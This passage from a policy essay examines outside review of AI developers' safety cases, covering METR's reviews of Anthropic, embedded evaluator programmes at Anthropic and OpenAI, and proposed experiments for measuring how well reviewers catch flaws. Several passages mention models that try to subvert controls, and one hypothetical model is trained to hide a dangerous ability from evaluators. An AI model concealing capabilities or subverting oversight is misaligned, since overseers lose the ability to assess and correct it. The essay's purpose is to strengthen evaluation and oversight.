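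METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to go on. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. Much of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

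The reviews had some effect. Anthropic revised the sabotage report, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. But METR was reviewing a model already on sale, and Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews. METR says Anthropic had this right because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic did not use the veto, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

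### Embedded evaluators

A reviewer who arrives at the end of development sees only what the developer chose to write down. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised this access in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

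According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 October for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced ten days later that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can challenge a redaction in public. Newer evaluators get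 less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In November it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

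Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI responds that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

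thezvi welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For a company that now requires safety cases before its researchers run certain jobs, that is a serious omission. An assessor might find the alignment tests excellent and never learn that a team had started a run without an approved case.

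### Whether outsiders can do the job

Sceptics doubt that outsiders have the time or knowledge to review a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

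Six people cannot check everything, but they could check a safety case, because they can see from it which claims matter most. METR found the weakness in Anthropic's survey by asking what the argument depended on and then reading the survey questions. If a small team chooses what to check and doesn't tell the company beforehand, staff also have a reason to keep all their records in order.

Reviewers may lack the expertise to judge some areas. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other kinds of dangerous research. METR thought this was probably correct but did not investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Specialists such as SecureBio can fill some of these gaps, but somebody then has to check the assumptions that connect one specialist's part to another's. Several of METR's best objections, however, required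 no special knowledge of AI. For example, a professional survey designer would have noticed that the lowest answer was "below 50%".

Developers also worry about trade secrets, and some of what they want to protect is relevant to risk. But METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public sabotage report and found that disclosing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. The public had to take METR's word for this, so it matters who pays METR and its competitors.

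Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such arrangements. If a public body appointed reviewers and paid them from a levy on all frontier developers, that would remove most of the conflict.

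### What happens when a reviewer says no

The arrangements differ most in what an objection can achieve. In all of them the developer writes the case.

| Reviewer | Who sets the standard | What the reviewer can see | What an objection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's executives | OpenAI | Whatever they ask for | Stops the training run |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's reports in spring 2026 | METR for the reasoning, Anthropic for the level of risk | The unredacted report and answers to questions | May lead Anthropic to revise the report |
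| METR inside Anthropic | The same | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with exceptions | METR can publish it |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Apollo for its conclusions, on claims agreed with OpenAI | Agreed models, data and employees | Apollo can publish it, subject to redactions |
| A government agency, as Amodei proposes | The agency | Results of compulsory outside tests | Blocks or withdraws the model |

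Today's outside reviewers can embarrass a developer but not stop it, and they depend on being asked to review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. METR has gained some independence by reporting on several companies together. The companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the publication, although METR says the exercise was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

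The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to using independent external auditors. OpenAI already counts its four assessors towards this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So a company can claim to meet its pledge with assessments whose scope it negotiated.

Legislation could go further. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and that Amodei now considers such laws insufficient. He wants qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of danger, and a government agency with the power to block a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. A law that only required an annual audit would achieve much less. If the company could choose the auditor, and the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own framework,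 the company would still set the standard. Under the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, the three companies would set it together.

A regulator with the power to block releases would need experienced staff, and few governments have enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot yet restrict a release. Its staff would learn to review cases, and the government could add powers if the evidence of serious risk grew. Courts could also use an old safety case to decide whether a developer had been negligent. This seems a sensible way to begin, provided the law sets a date for deciding whether to add the stronger powers. Otherwise the regulator would be another reviewer that developers can ignore.

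No row of the table includes the people who bear the risk. They cannot review a technical argument, but a legislature can decide on their behalf how much risk is tolerable and assign an agency to apply that decision. The developer would write the safety case, reviewers whom the developer had neither chosen nor paid would examine it, and the agency would approve or reject it.

### Planting flaws

Even with this arrangement, the regulator would need to know how often reviewers miss serious flaws. Engineers have long known that safety arguments contain bad reasoning. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and two colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real arguments. The taxonomy helps reviewers know what to look for, but it does not measure what share of the fallacies they find.

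METR's reviews leave the same question open, since nobody knows how many flaws Anthropic's reports contained. METR certainly missed one the first time. In March it wrote that all five employees had changed their survey answers, but Anthropic told it during the later review that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

Researchers could measure the miss rate by planting flaws in some of a set of safety cases, such as test results from an earlier version of the model or a missing step between a score and a claim. Reviewers would not know which cases had been altered, or how. Suppose they find 24 of 40 planted flaws, or 60%, along with 9 that the authors had made by accident. If the accidental flaws were equally easy to find, there were probably about 15 of them, and 6 remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because an error that its own author missed is probably harder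 to spot than a planted one.

The researchers should also include unaltered cases, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every flaw. If reviewers missed most of the planted flaws that would overturn a case's conclusion, a regulator should not treat their approval as strong evidence of safety. That result would be evidence against the reviewers but perhaps not against safety cases, since the same reviewers might have done even worse with another kind of document.

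### Safety cases against plain reports

Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence with the same planted flaws. One group would get a structured safety case and the other an ordinary risk report, both written in the same number of hours. This would directly test Greenblatt's view that a plain risk analysis is often more useful.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers of plain reports catch 50% of flaws and reviewers of safety cases catch 60%, researchers need about 390 chances to catch a flaw in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. With ten flaws per reviewer, each group would need 39 reviewers, or rather more, because one person's ten results are not independent. Recruiting that many qualified people would be hard, but it would cost less than training a frontier model.

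Each reviewer should also say how confident they are that the system is safe. The worst result would be that a structured case makes reviewers more confident without helping them find more flaws, because the method would then be doing harm. If the two groups did equally well in every respect, developers could drop the charts and write plain reports, as long as they still had to state their reasons and submit them to outsiders.

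### The same model, argued twice

In another experiment, two teams would receive the same model and budget, and each would write a safety case without talking to the other. If one team concluded that the model was safe to release and the other that it was not, the verdict would depend partly on who wrote the case.

A harder version would use two models, one safe and the other trained to hide a dangerous ability. Researchers would give each model to ten teams, without telling anyone that the two differed, and ask every team to make the best honest case for release. Independent reviewers would then approve or reject the twenty cases. Suppose they approved nine of the ten cases for the safe model and two of the ten for the dangerous one. A reader who was 50% confident that a model was safe would then become about 82% confident on learning that its case had been approved. If the reviewers instead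 approved eight of the ten cases for the dangerous model, the reader's confidence would rise only to 53%, and confirmation bias would be a likely explanation for so many mistaken approvals.

Of all these results, the last would be the most damaging, because better charts and stricter formatting could not fix the problem.

### Scoring predictions

These experiments take place under artificial conditions, but a developer's predictions can be checked against what happens after release. METR complained that Anthropic's sabotage report made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. The staff survey did include a prediction about the next three months, but it is almost impossible to score because "below 50%" would have been a reasonable answer whether the event was very unlikely or almost as likely as not.

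A developer could instead give a probability and a date for each of twenty events, such as whether anyone outside the company will publish a jailbreak that defeats a certain filter within six months. If it is 90% confident in each prediction, about 18 should come true. If only 14 do, the developer was almost certainly overconfident, because, assuming the events are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. Reviewers should choose the events, or the developer will pick easy ones.

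Success with such predictions would not prove that the developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe was right, since nobody can check that estimate in time to use it. Failure would be more informative, because a developer that is regularly wrong about when people will break its filters gives everyone a reason to distrust what it says about rarer and worse events. If developers that write safety cases predicted no better than those that write ordinary reports, it would be hard to argue that writing the case had made them understand their systems.
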